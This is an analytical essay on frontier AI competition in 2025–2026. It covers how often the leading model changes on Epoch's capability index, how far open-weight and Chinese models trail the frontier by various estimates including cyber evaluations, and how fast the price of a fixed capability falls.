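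Outside testers also had trouble measuring what Fable 5 could do. Its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model, and *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, from DeepLearning.AI, reports that even professional testers couldn't readily tell which model had answered. On the coding test ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%. Such scores understate Fable 5's own ability, although customers who sent the same requests would also have been switched to the weaker model.

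The leads that followed were clearer. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra early that month. Astra took the record by two points, and by November its score was 169. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, OpenAI reported that Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes per task.

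Astra led for about two months, until Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Fable 5.2 scored 174. Epoch's trend, fitted to earlier records, gave a forecast of about 168 for that week, with a 90% range of 164.5 to 174.1. The new record was therefore near the top of that range and six points above the forecast, a gap equal to about five months of progress at the usual rate. Some of the gap may come from re-estimating the scores, since Astra's had also risen by three points after Epoch fitted the trend.

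Fable 5.2's five-point lead on the ECI lasted little more than a week. By 17 November, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, and the two models were roughly level at the top of the index, according to Hong (2026) in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Hong also tried both on real tasks from Epoch's own work, and neither met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. On the Intelligence Index, which uses different tests, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second.

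The table shows nine changes of developer, and the autumn's two bring the total to 11. Globaia, which charts Epoch's data, counts 12 between GPT-4 and Fable 5.2, possibly because scores have been re-estimated. By either count, a different developer has taken the record about once every three months since early 2024, roughly half as often as the seven-week figure suggests.

### Leapfrogging

Because developers release models at different times, the top model can change often even when no developer overtakes another in what it can build.

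Suppose two developers, A and B, are equally good. The best model that either could release improves by 14 points a year, the pace of the ECI record since September 2024. Each releases a model every 100 days, and B's releases fall halfway between A's. In 50 days the trend rises by 14 × 50/365, or about 1.9 points. If A's first model scores 160, B's scores 161.9 50 days later, and A's next scores 163.8 after another 50 days. Whichever developer released last has the lead, which changes hands about seven times a year, by about 1.9 points each time.

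Now suppose B is permanently 30 days behind A, which lowers its scores by about 1.2 points. Each B release still takes the top spot, by 0.8 points, and keeps it for 50 days. At 60 days behind, B's new models would score 0.4 points less than A's latest, and B would never lead. In this simple model, the top spot keeps changing hands as long as the lag is shorter than half the interval between a developer's releases, so the number of changes doesn't show whether the two developers are level or several weeks apart.

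The real record has moved at about the same pace. From o1-mini to Fable 5, there were 12 new records, one every 53 days on average, with an average gain of 2.2 points. But the two sides did not take turns as A and B do. OpenAI beat its own record seven times, because it was releasing models faster than its rivals could pass them.

Leads have also become shorter because developers release models more often. SemiAnalysis divides language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning (from OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024) and agents (from 2025). The average interval between releases fell from 213 days in the first era to 120 in the second and 51 in the third. The last figure covers only OpenAI and Anthropic, so the three may not be strictly comparable, but this difference is unlikely to explain much of a fourfold fall.

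The progress made between releases has shrunk much less than the time between them. Before reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, the ECI record rose by 6 points a year, so the 213 days between releases brought 3.5 points of progress. The record now rises by 14 points a year, so 51 days bring about 2 points. Developers are releasing smaller improvements more often, which leaves a rival's model less time at the top. Google did the same in November, when it released Gemini 4 Neon within weeks of Gemini 4 Carbon. Artificial Analysis describes Neon as a small gain in intelligence at about 17% lower cost per task.

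The Decoder offers two interpretations of GPT-4's long time as the top model: GPT-4 was an outlier that rivals needed a year to match, and competition has become much fiercer since. There is good evidence for both. Before Claude 3 Opus, the best model from another developer was Anthropic's Claude Instant, which scored 121, about five points below GPT-4. Several companies now release models within about five points of the record.

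OpenAI's own priorities mattered too. SemiAnalysis argues that OpenAI designed GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o to make GPT-4 cheaper and faster, not smarter. The first version of GPT-4 Turbo scores 126.0, 0.2 points below GPT-4. If it had scored slightly higher, it would have ended GPT-4's record before any rival did, and OpenAI's position would have been just as strong.

### Which changes are distinguishable

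Epoch AI's July count treats any increase in the estimated score, however small, as a change of leader. A new record typically adds about two points, but Epoch's interval for Fable 5's score ran from 158 to 169 that month. By September the interval had narrowed to between 159 and 166, still more than six points wide.

A simple, strict test is to accept a new leader only if its whole interval lies above that of the model it replaced. Just two of the 17 changes pass: o1-mini replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and o1 replacing o1-mini. Both came from the introduction of reasoning models, and each was a gain of more than six points.

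Small gains add up, however, so a model can be clearly better than an earlier leader without being clearly better than the latest one. Starting from GPT-4 and moving on only when a model is clear of the last accepted leader gives six changes instead of 17:

| Clear leader | Date | Days until the next |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 Mar 2023 | 548 |
| o1-mini | 12 Sep 2024 | 96 |
| o1 | 17 Dec 2024 | 120 |
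| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | 113 |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 103 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 Nov 2025 | 107 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 Mar 2026 | none by 1 September |

By this measure, GPT-4's lead lasted 18 months, and later leads lasted three to four months each. Even Fable 5 was not clearly ahead of GPT-5.4 Pro, which had come out three months earlier.

This test rejects too much, because two intervals can overlap even when one model is very probably better. If the errors in two scores are independent and roughly normal, the probability that the higher-scoring model really is the better one is

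*P* = Φ(*g* / √(*s*₁² + *s*₂²))

Here *g* is the gap in points, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and each *s* is a model's standard error, which is the width of its 90% interval divided by 3.29. Epoch estimates all the scores together, so the errors are not independent and the results are approximate.

Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro are 0.8 points apart, with standard errors of about 2.0 and 1.8, so the probability that the higher-scoring model is really ahead is 61%. For GPT-5.5 Pro's 3.2-point gain over GPT-5.4 Pro, the probability is 91%, although their intervals overlap. In the example with A and B, a 1.9-point lead would give about 76% if the errors were as large as Fable 5's, so the wrong model would rank first roughly one time in four. Fable 5.2's five-point lead over GPT-6 Astra would give about 97% with errors of the same size.

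Revisions have already reversed some of these rankings. In Epoch AI's data from December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 and GPT-5.2 scored 152.0, so Google appeared to have kept its lead after OpenAI's release. The September 2026 data put GPT-5.2 ahead by 0.3 points. They also include GPT-5.2 Pro, which had no score in December and now counts as the model that ended Google's lead after 23 days.

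### Rivals that did not return to the top

In the example, a developer that loses the lead regains it with its next release, but many real developers never lead. Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have held the ECI record since GPT-4. All three are American, and Epoch AI found that every frontier model since 2023 has also been American.

In July 2024, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B scored only one point below the record. Meta's next large release, Llama 4 Maverick, was more than 11 points below.

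| Meta's model | Released | ECI | Record at the time | Gap | Backward-looking lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 129.0 | 130.0 | 1.0 | 1 month |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 133.0 | 144.6 | 11.6 | 7 months |
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | 152.6 | 158.6 | 6.0 | 5 months |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | August 2026 | 155.2 | 162.5 | 7.3 | 6 months |

Much of the gap in 2025 came from the move to reasoning models, and Maverick was not one. But it was also 4.6 points behind the best model without reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which had scored 137.6 that February. It was about level with a non-reasoning model that DeepSeek had released in December. According to SemiAnalysis, Maverick ended the optimism about open models that DeepSeek's R1 had created in January.

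Meta then reorganised its AI research, and a year passed before it released another model that Epoch scored. Muse Spark scored almost 20 points higher than Maverick, while the record rose by 14, so Meta's gap to the record roughly halved. The next two updates gained less than the record did, and the gap widened again. At the current pace of releases, good timing can make up for about two points, so a developer that is seven points behind can't regain the top through timing alone.

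xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has followed a similar course. Grok 4 was 0.6 points below the record in July 2025, and Grok 4.6 was 6.3 below it in August 2026. Google has not held the record since December 2025, although Gemini 3.1 Pro came within two points of it in February.

A developer can regain the record after a long absence. Anthropic went almost 21 months without it before Fable 5. SemiAnalysis notes that Anthropic never competed for the top of the leaderboards during the reasoning era and was turning Claude into the default coding agent instead. But its flagship models in those months scored only one to four points below the record at release, so it had a much smaller gap to close than Meta did after Llama 4.

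## How far behind the followers are, and why estimates differ

Few followers regain the record as Anthropic did. For the rest, the important measure is how far behind they stay. Published estimates of this lag for the best open-weight and Chinese models range from about two months to ten. The estimates mostly concern the same few models, but they differ because analysts chose different tests, defined catching up differently and ended their measurements on different dates.

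### The main estimates

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of about three months, or 7 points on the ECI, since January 2023. It put the lag at four months, or 8 points, for the first five months of 2026. In October 2026, Barry estimated a longer lag for cybersecurity alone in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

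CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind the frontier, twice Epoch's estimate for the same spring. *How far behind are open models* (Ihle et al., 2026) reports lags close to both estimates from one set of 17 benchmarks, depending on whether the questions were public. Raschka's figures from 3 December are the most recent and cover Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model.

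| Estimate | Follower | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best open-weight models | ECI | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models | ECI | 4 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine tests in five domains | 8 months |
| Ihle and colleagues, 2026 | Best open-weight models | Nine public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| Ihle and colleagues, 2026 | Best open-weight models | Eight private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
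| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity tests | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Progress Index | 64 days at release, 93 on 3 December |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | Progress Index | 175 days at release, 177 on 3 December |

### Public tests and private tests

Ihle and colleagues set thresholds on each benchmark, usually every 5 percentage points. They then measured the time from when a closed model first crossed each threshold to when an open-weight model first did. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 crossed them in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months for each. The full dataset has about 110 crossings. Recent lags on private benchmarks, whose questions the testers keep secret, were almost twice as long as those on public ones.

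The likely reason is that developers of open-weight models leave some test questions in their training data, or train heavily on material that resembles the tests. Ihle and colleagues suspect that private scores are also inflated, though less so, because developers know what kinds of task to expect. If so, the lag on real work would be longer than even the private tests show, though they call this speculation.

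The private figure could also be too high. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, where a faulty set-up can lower scores without anyone noticing. FrontierMath and ARC-AGI may also have favoured closed models, because OpenAI has had access to FrontierMath material and ARC-AGI questions have passed through closed developers' servers.

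CAISI avoided the hosting problem by running DeepSeek V4 Pro on cloud servers it controlled, and checked the set-up by reproducing the score DeepSeek reported on GPQA Diamond. Its results explain how DeepSeek could claim a lag of about two months while CAISI found eight. The table compares V4 Pro, released in April 2026, with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
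|---|---|---|
| Three school mathematics contests (average) | 96% | 94% |
| FrontierScience | 74% | 72% |
| GPQA Diamond | 90% | 91% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 74% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 32% | 46% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 44% | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 46% | 63% |

On mathematics and science, DeepSeek's model was about level with Opus 4.6, which fits DeepSeek's claim. It was far behind on the last three tests, none of which appeared in DeepSeek's report. Across all the tests, CAISI found it similar to GPT-5, released more than eight months earlier. CTF-Archive-Diamond is public, so secret questions can't fully explain the difference in results. The kind of work also matters, and the mathematics contests are too easy to reveal much of a lag.

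CAISI is a US government body grading a Chinese model, partly on questions that outsiders can't check, so it is natural to suspect that it picked tests DeepSeek would fail. CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks in advance and selected none based on results, but a set chosen in advance can still favour one side. Abstract reasoning and cybersecurity each had a fifth of the weight and, in this evaluation, a single test. PortBench had another tenth, so if only these nine tests counted, the three on which DeepSeek did worst would make up half of its score. CAISI also ran only part of the cybersecurity test on DeepSeek's model and estimated the rest.

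Another problem, which a reader of the study by Ihle and colleagues pointed out, is that CAISI's scores on ARC-AGI-2 are lower than those from the test's organisers. CAISI gave Opus 4.6 63%, against the organisers' figure of about 69%, and GPT-5.5 79%, against 85%. Ihle and colleagues were reluctant to add CAISI's results to their data because CAISI had run the models under different conditions. But those conditions affect CAISI's estimate of the lag only if they lowered the score of DeepSeek's model more than those of the American models. The two American scores were lower by about the same amount, but the reader had no official score for DeepSeek's model to compare.

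Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a similar gap between a developer's claim and CAISI's own test results. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability, which implies a lag of two months at most. CAISI found the model's overall capability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was released six months before GLM-5.2. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%.

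CAISI estimated a lag of eight months for Chinese developers in May and six in July. Part of the difference may come from a change in the tests, because the July results include no test of abstract reasoning, which had been one of DeepSeek's weakest areas. The two estimates therefore don't show that Chinese developers were catching up.

### Cybersecurity and other single fields

A model's lag in one field can be quite different from its overall lag. GLM-5.2 was six months behind overall, but CAISI put its cyber capabilities on a par with those of Opus 4.6, released only four months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that the same model's lag depended on the length of the task. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it. On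 simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on the short tasks and at least seven on the networks.

AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence. It has few such networks, and it can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long task. Either problem would still matter to an attacker.

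The gap between models is wider on the most difficult steps. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested models on a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. On a separate test of 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, the best models ran code of their choice in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

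Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, did much better. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported for Anthropic, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that it could build complete exploits by itself. Anthropic had first announced this ability in Mythos Preview about five months earlier. Anthropic competes with Z.ai. GLM-5.3 could also have this ability without being as good at it as Mythos Preview.

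Barry estimates a lag of six to seven months for the same model, but the two estimates may be consistent. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe Barry's comparison as one with the top closed models "from 6-7 months ago", which suggests that Epoch counted back from October. SemiAnalysis was already discussing GLM-5.3 on 21 August. If the model was out by then, its lag at release was about two months shorter, or roughly five months.

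The lag is also long in vision. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, open-weight models were about seven months behind on a test that uses photographs of partly assembled IKEA furniture.

### What counts as catching up

Epoch AI's estimate of four months uses a lenient test of whether an open-weight model has caught up. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model and looked for the last day on which the frontier was not significantly better. It recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the test scores, and counted the open-weight model as level with a closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5% of these recalculations. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model's actual score to be higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

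The estimated lag can depend heavily on the rule used to measure it. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on the ECI. Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score on 18 November 2025, so the lag was 153 days under the strict rule. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 2.6 points more than Kimi. If the lenient rule treated that difference as noise, Kimi would count as level with the frontier as it stood until GPT-5.3 Codex came out on 5 February 2026, and its lag would be 74 days.

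Any errors the lenient rule introduces favour the followers. The rule also helps models with few test results, because their scores are more uncertain and so harder to distinguish from better ones. Six months is therefore the fairer of Epoch's two averages, and it is closer to what CAISI found.

Epoch's estimate from October 2025 used a similar allowance. Epoch counted DeepSeek-V2 as having caught up with GPT-4 after about 14 months, although DeepSeek-V2 scored 125 and GPT-4 scored 126. It also counted Llama 3.1 405B as level with the best closed model when Meta released it in July 2024, a lag of zero. Raschka, who uses a different index and makes no such allowance, puts that lag at 71 days.

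The threshold method of Ihle and colleagues tends to give longer lags. When a new open-weight model is much better than earlier ones, it crosses several thresholds on the same day, including lower ones that closed models passed long before. When a reader asked how Kimi K2.5 could be ten months behind on ARC-AGI-2, Ihle and colleagues replied that the model itself was less far behind, but it had crossed a threshold that closed models had passed ten months earlier. The method measures how long each gap lasted, so it leaves out gaps that no open-weight model has closed yet.

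An analyst can also fit one trend line to the leaders' scores and another to the followers', then measure the distance between them. scaling01 prefers this method because real models rarely have the same score. Matching a follower's model to the leader's next model above it makes the lag too short, while matching it to the next one below makes the lag too long. A trend line avoids that choice but is slow to reflect a real change of pace, because it still gives weight to a follower's weaker earlier models after an unusually good release.

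### When the clock stops

A model's lag is shortest on the day it is released, but a developer may launch an open-weight model before publishing its weights. Raschka gives Kimi K3.1 Pro a lag of 64 days, counting to the day its weights were published. Franzen reported that Moonshot had already launched the model on 23 October, which makes the lag 52 days. The shorter figure applies to customers who rent the model from Moonshot, and the longer one to those who want to download it.

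Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when Moonshot published its weights in late July, and 195 days behind by the time the weights of K3.1 Pro replaced it in November. Someone who used the latest Kimi weights throughout those 100 days would have been about 145 days behind on average.

This also makes Epoch AI's two general estimates hard to compare. In October 2025, Epoch AI averaged the time open-weight models took to reach each level of capability. In May 2026, it averaged the lag over every day in the period it studied, so the waiting time between open-weight releases counted. The earlier estimate also had a wide 90% interval, from 1.1 to 5.3 months. The rise from three months to four is therefore weak evidence that the lag grew.

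Release dates can also understate the gap between developers. If the leader tests a finished model for longer than the follower does, the gap between their public models will look smaller than the gap between their research. SemiAnalysis assumes that Mythos finished training in mid-February 2026, 114 days before Anthropic released Fable 5. But it notes that such delays are not new, since OpenAI held GPT-4 for 218 days after training.

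### Open-weight, Chinese and closed followers

CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones, while Epoch and Raschka compare open-weight models with closed ones. The two comparisons have been nearly the same since mid-2024, because most of the best open-weight models have come from China. Ihle and colleagues repeated their analysis with only Chinese open-weight models and got basically the same results for the period since Llama 3.1 came out in July 2024. Before that, Chinese models were notably further behind than open-weight models in general.

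Chinese models and open-weight models are still different groups. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max is Chinese but closed, and Amazon's Ergo is open-weight but American, so each counts in only one of the comparisons. On Raschka's figures, the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the frontier in December, and the best American one was about six months behind. A company that wants to run a model itself but can't use a Chinese one is therefore about six months behind.

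Some followers are neither open nor Chinese. Mantell and Stewart reported on 23 October that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had tied with Fable 5.1 on the ECI. Fable 5.1 had come out 52 days earlier, so Google was less than two months behind.

### Kimi K3 in July 2026

Estimates for Kimi K3 varied particularly widely because analysts measured it in several ways within days of its announcement on 16 July. Moonshot chose 35 tests to publish. K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, then a week old, on 19 of them, but lost to Fable 5 on most of the 35. Objecting to the selection, scaling01 noted that 24 of the tests covered vision or work as an agent, while none covered cybersecurity, long documents or serious mathematics.

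scaling01 then measured the lag on two indices, using both neighbouring models and trend lines. The table adds Raschka's figure and one difficult mathematics test.

| Measure | K3's position | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's 35 tests | Ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 | Perhaps none |
| Intelligence Index, neighbouring models | Between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 | 1.2–1.6 months |
| Intelligence Index, trend lines | Chinese trend against American trend | 2.9 months |
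| Progress Index, from publication of the weights | Level the frontier reached in late April | 3.1 months |
| Preliminary ECI, neighbouring models | Between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4–5.3 months |
| ECI, trend lines | Chinese trend against American trend | 6.1 months |
| FrontierMath | Below GPT-5.2 Pro | More than 7 months |

The choice of index affected the estimate more than the choice between neighbours and trend lines. K3 was good at the agent tasks and short coding problems that dominated the Intelligence Index, but weak on FrontierMath, which the preliminary ECI included. K3 was also weak at professional work. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives Fable 5 a lead of 92 rating points over K3 on GDPval-AA, which compares models on such work. With that lead, a grader should prefer Fable's work about 63% of the time.

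These are all backward-looking lags. For the forward-looking lag, scaling01 estimated when Chinese developers would match Mythos Preview, which was not on general sale. It put Mythos Preview's ECI at about 161, and K3's was 155.5. Moonshot's scores had been rising by 13.8 points a year, so it would need almost five more months to gain the other 5.5 points, on top of the more than three months that had passed since Mythos Preview's launch on 7 April.

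scaling01's fitted trend put Moonshot's match on 23 December, 8.6 months after the launch, and Z.ai's on 31 December. Allowing for uncertainty in both trends, the range was about 7 to 12 months. This is shorter than the 11 months projected from the trend for all Chinese models, because Z.ai was improving faster than that trend and Moonshot's recent models were already above it.

Moonshot may have reached Mythos Preview's level sooner than projected. It launched Kimi K3.1 Pro 6.5 months after Mythos Preview, just before the start of the projected range. On the Progress Index, K3.1 Pro scored higher than Fable 5, whose ECI in July was about the same as scaling01's estimate for Mythos Preview. But the projection was for the ECI, and K3 had looked weaker on that index than on those from Artificial Analysis.

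### Whether catch-up time halves with each era

The most optimistic claim for open-weight models comes from SemiAnalysis, which argued in August 2026 that the time they take to catch up with closed models halves from one era to the next. For each of its three eras, SemiAnalysis averaged scores on benchmarks typical of the time, then measured how long an open-weight model took to match the era's first important closed model.

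| Era | Closed model | Open-weight model that matched it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | About 17 months |
| Reasoning | o1-preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek R1 update, May 2025 | 8.5 months |
| Agents | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 4.8 months |
| Agents (alternative) | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 months |

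The 17-month period starts in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-3.5 Turbo to developers. Using different tests for each era makes sense because old tests stop distinguishing the strongest models. But three eras give only three data points, and each depends on choices that could reasonably have been different.

The last era is the easiest to check, because SemiAnalysis gives figures for both possible leaders. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on its tests, but SemiAnalysis starts the era with Opus because experts found it more reliable in use. That choice is reasonable, but SemiAnalysis then uses benchmark scores, not user experience, to decide when a follower has caught up. With GPT-5.2 as the leader, the catch-up time falls by 30% instead of almost halving. CAISI's result supports the longer catch-up time, since CAISI also found GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2.

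In the reasoning era, the result depends on when one counts DeepSeek as having caught up. On SemiAnalysis's tests, the original R1 was still 12 points behind in January 2025, and only the May update closed the gap. Raschka finds that the original R1 had already reached a level on the Progress Index that the frontier passed 130 days (4.3 months) earlier. Ihle and colleagues also count it as matching o1-preview on several thresholds.

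The early era could start with GPT-4, the best model of its time, instead of GPT-3.5 Turbo. By Epoch's lenient rule, an open-weight model caught up with GPT-4 after about 14 months. With these alternatives, the lag goes from 14 months to 4.3 and then to 6. Catch-up was clearly slower in 2023 than it is now, but the lag halves steadily only with SemiAnalysis's choices.

Other evidence on whether the lag has grown or shrunk since early 2025 is mixed. Ihle and colleagues found that it was shortest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since, on both public and private tests. The public and private tests share no benchmarks, which makes the result more convincing. In cybersecurity, AISI found a shrinking lag, of 6–10 months through most of 2025 and 4–7 months for the models it tested in 2026. In Raschka's figures, the lag at release rose from 71 days for Llama 3.1 to 130 for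 R1, then fell to 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for K3.1 Pro.

Forecasts disagree just as much. Using METR's measurements of how long a task models can complete, Mozilla estimated in September that open-weight models were 4.4 months behind closed ones. It found that task length was doubling every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed models. At those rates, open-weight models would reach the closed models' current level in about three months and overtake them within a year. Mozilla calls its calculation simplified, and METR has tested few recent open-weight models. scaling01's trend lines from July show Chinese models overtaking American ones on the Intelligence Index in late 2027, but never on the ECI.

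Users may still prefer the leader's model after a follower has caught up on a set of tests. In the summer of 2026, Kimi K3 was already ahead of Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis's own scoring for the agent era, but the firm's staff still preferred Fable for their daily work. This was partly because of the software Anthropic had built around it and partly because they thought developers could easily train for public benchmarks.

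## How fast the price of a fixed capability falls

By the time a follower matches a leading model, the work the leader could do at launch usually costs much less. Epoch AI most recently estimated that the price of a fixed capability falls by a factor of 13 a year, halving about every 3.2 months. Other researchers have published yearly factors from less than 2 to 900. The estimates differ mainly because researchers define price differently and track different models.

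### From price lists to a rate

To measure this fall in price, an analyst picks a benchmark score, finds the cheapest model that reaches it at each date, and fits a line to the logarithm of those prices. *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (Adamczewski, 2025), published by Epoch AI, applies this method to prices per token. One of the scores it uses is 33% on GPQA Diamond, the level of the original GPT-4.

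| Date | Cheapest model scoring at least 33% | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 |

If a price falls by the same factor every year, its logarithm falls in a straight line:

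log *P* = *a* − *bt*

Here *P* is the price, *t* is the time in years, and the yearly factor is *e* to the power *b*. Epoch AI got a factor of 40 for these six models, while the first and last prices alone give about 26. The results differ because the price fell more than a hundredfold in the six months to May 2024 and hardly moved in the next seven months, so no straight line fits well.

### Cost per token and cost per answer

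A price per token is only part of what an answer costs:

cost = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

*The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Zou, 2026) compared eight reasoning models on 12 kinds of task. In 32% of comparisons between two models, the one with the lower list price cost more to run. Gemini 3 Flash's list price was 80% below GPT-5.4's, yet it cost 38% more across all the tasks, which implies that it used roughly seven times as many tokens. When the same model answered the same question more than once, the length of its reasoning varied by a factor of up to 9.7.

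Comparing prices per token without accounting for quality can also make the fall look too slow. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports a 600-fold fall from GPT-3, at $60 per million tokens in June 2020, to Gemini 2.0 Flash, at $0.10 in February 2025. That is a factor of about 4 a year, but Gemini 2.0 Flash is far better than GPT-3. In Epoch AI's 2025 data, the price of matching GPT-3 on MMLU fell from $60 to $0.07 per million tokens in less than three years, a factor of about 10 a year.

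Epoch AI checked in 2025 whether longer answers had distorted its estimated rates of price decline. According to a passage quoted on the blog Simian Words, the cost of running whole evaluations had fallen about as fast as prices per token. But reasoning models were new then, and they generate much more text than the models that made up most of the data.

### The plunging price of thought

In *The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI, Roodman and Emberson (2026) directly measured the cost of answers on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess, using data from 2023 onwards. For each score and date, they looked for the cheapest way to reach that score. According to Zhu, they searched across models, reasoning settings and token budgets, so a strong model at low effort could count as the cheapest option.

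On average, the cost of reaching a given score fell by 47% a quarter. After four such quarters, 0.53⁴ or about 8% of the original price is left, which is roughly a thirteenth. The halving time follows from the yearly factor *f*:

halving time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln *f*

If the price of a fixed capability falls by a factor of 13 a year, it halves every 3.2 months (12 × ln 2 / ln 13). Rates of decline vary widely around the average. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises the differences by type of task and by how long ago a model first reached the score.

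| What is priced | Fall per quarter | Yearly factor | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five benchmarks | 47% | 13 | 3.2 months |
| Game puzzles | 39–43% | 7–10 | 3.6–4.3 months |
| Mathematics | 50–52% | 16–19 | 2.8–3.0 months |
| A score that a model has only just reached | 66% | 75 | 1.9 months |
| The same score two years later | 32% | 4.7 | 5.4 months |

The last two rows matter most to a developer with a lead. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can charge a premium for a new capability only briefly, until competition and better technology bring the price down. In early December, Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag was 93 days. In that time, the price of a fixed capability falls by almost half at the average rate, and by two-thirds at the rate for a newly reached score.

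Prices don't fall smoothly either. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) notes that costs on FrontierMath changed little between 2025 and 2026, then dropped sharply in mid-2026, so a company that budgeted for a steady 13-fold fall could have waited a long time for prices to drop.

Two rougher estimates are of the same order of magnitude. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* claims that the company's small model GPT-5.6 Luna matches the frontier of a year earlier at about 6% of the cost per task, a factor of about 17. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* calculates a factor of about 30 from Artificial Analysis's costs per task. OpenAI was promoting its own model, and both estimates cover a single recent year, in which prices may have fallen unusually fast.

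Roodman and Bye also compare AI with older technologies and find that its price has halved 18 times as fast as that of lithium batteries. Batteries became about 100 times cheaper between 1991 and 2024, halving in price every five years. TechSpot points out that the comparison is uneven because the computing series stops in 2001, the electricity series stops in 1973, and the AI figures before 2023 are extrapolations. Roodman and Bye call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market and advise against reading their numbers as exact.

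### Checking the best-known example

Press coverage of the Epoch report mostly repeated one example. In January 2025, a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond cost $0.30 a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold fall in price.

Roodman and Bye call the first model o3 and date its release to 31 January 2025. TechSpot and Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, repeat the name. But OpenAI released o3-mini on that day and o3 on 16 April. The date suggests the model was o3-mini, although 30 cents a question seems more likely for o3 than for a small, cheap model. If it was o3, the price took about 15 months to fall.

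The threshold is unclear too. TechSpot gives the report's main threshold on GPQA Diamond as 81.25%, not 75%. The two figures may describe the same threshold, since guessing on four-option questions scores 25% on average, and 81.25% is three-quarters of the way from 25% to 100%. A threshold of 81.25% would also fit o3 better than o3-mini.

The later price in the example depends on whether it was taken before or after OpenAI cut Luna's prices. Artificial Analysis (2026) listed Luna at $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens when it launched on 9 July. Three weeks later, OpenAI cut both prices by 80%, to $0.20 and $1.20 (Axios, *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices*, 2026). At the new price, $0.0004 buys at most 333 tokens of output, compared with 67 at the launch price, which is very little for a graduate-level science question. "Just under 18 months" also fits the date of the cut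 better than the launch. The example therefore almost certainly uses the lower price, and the price had fallen about 145-fold by Luna's launch.

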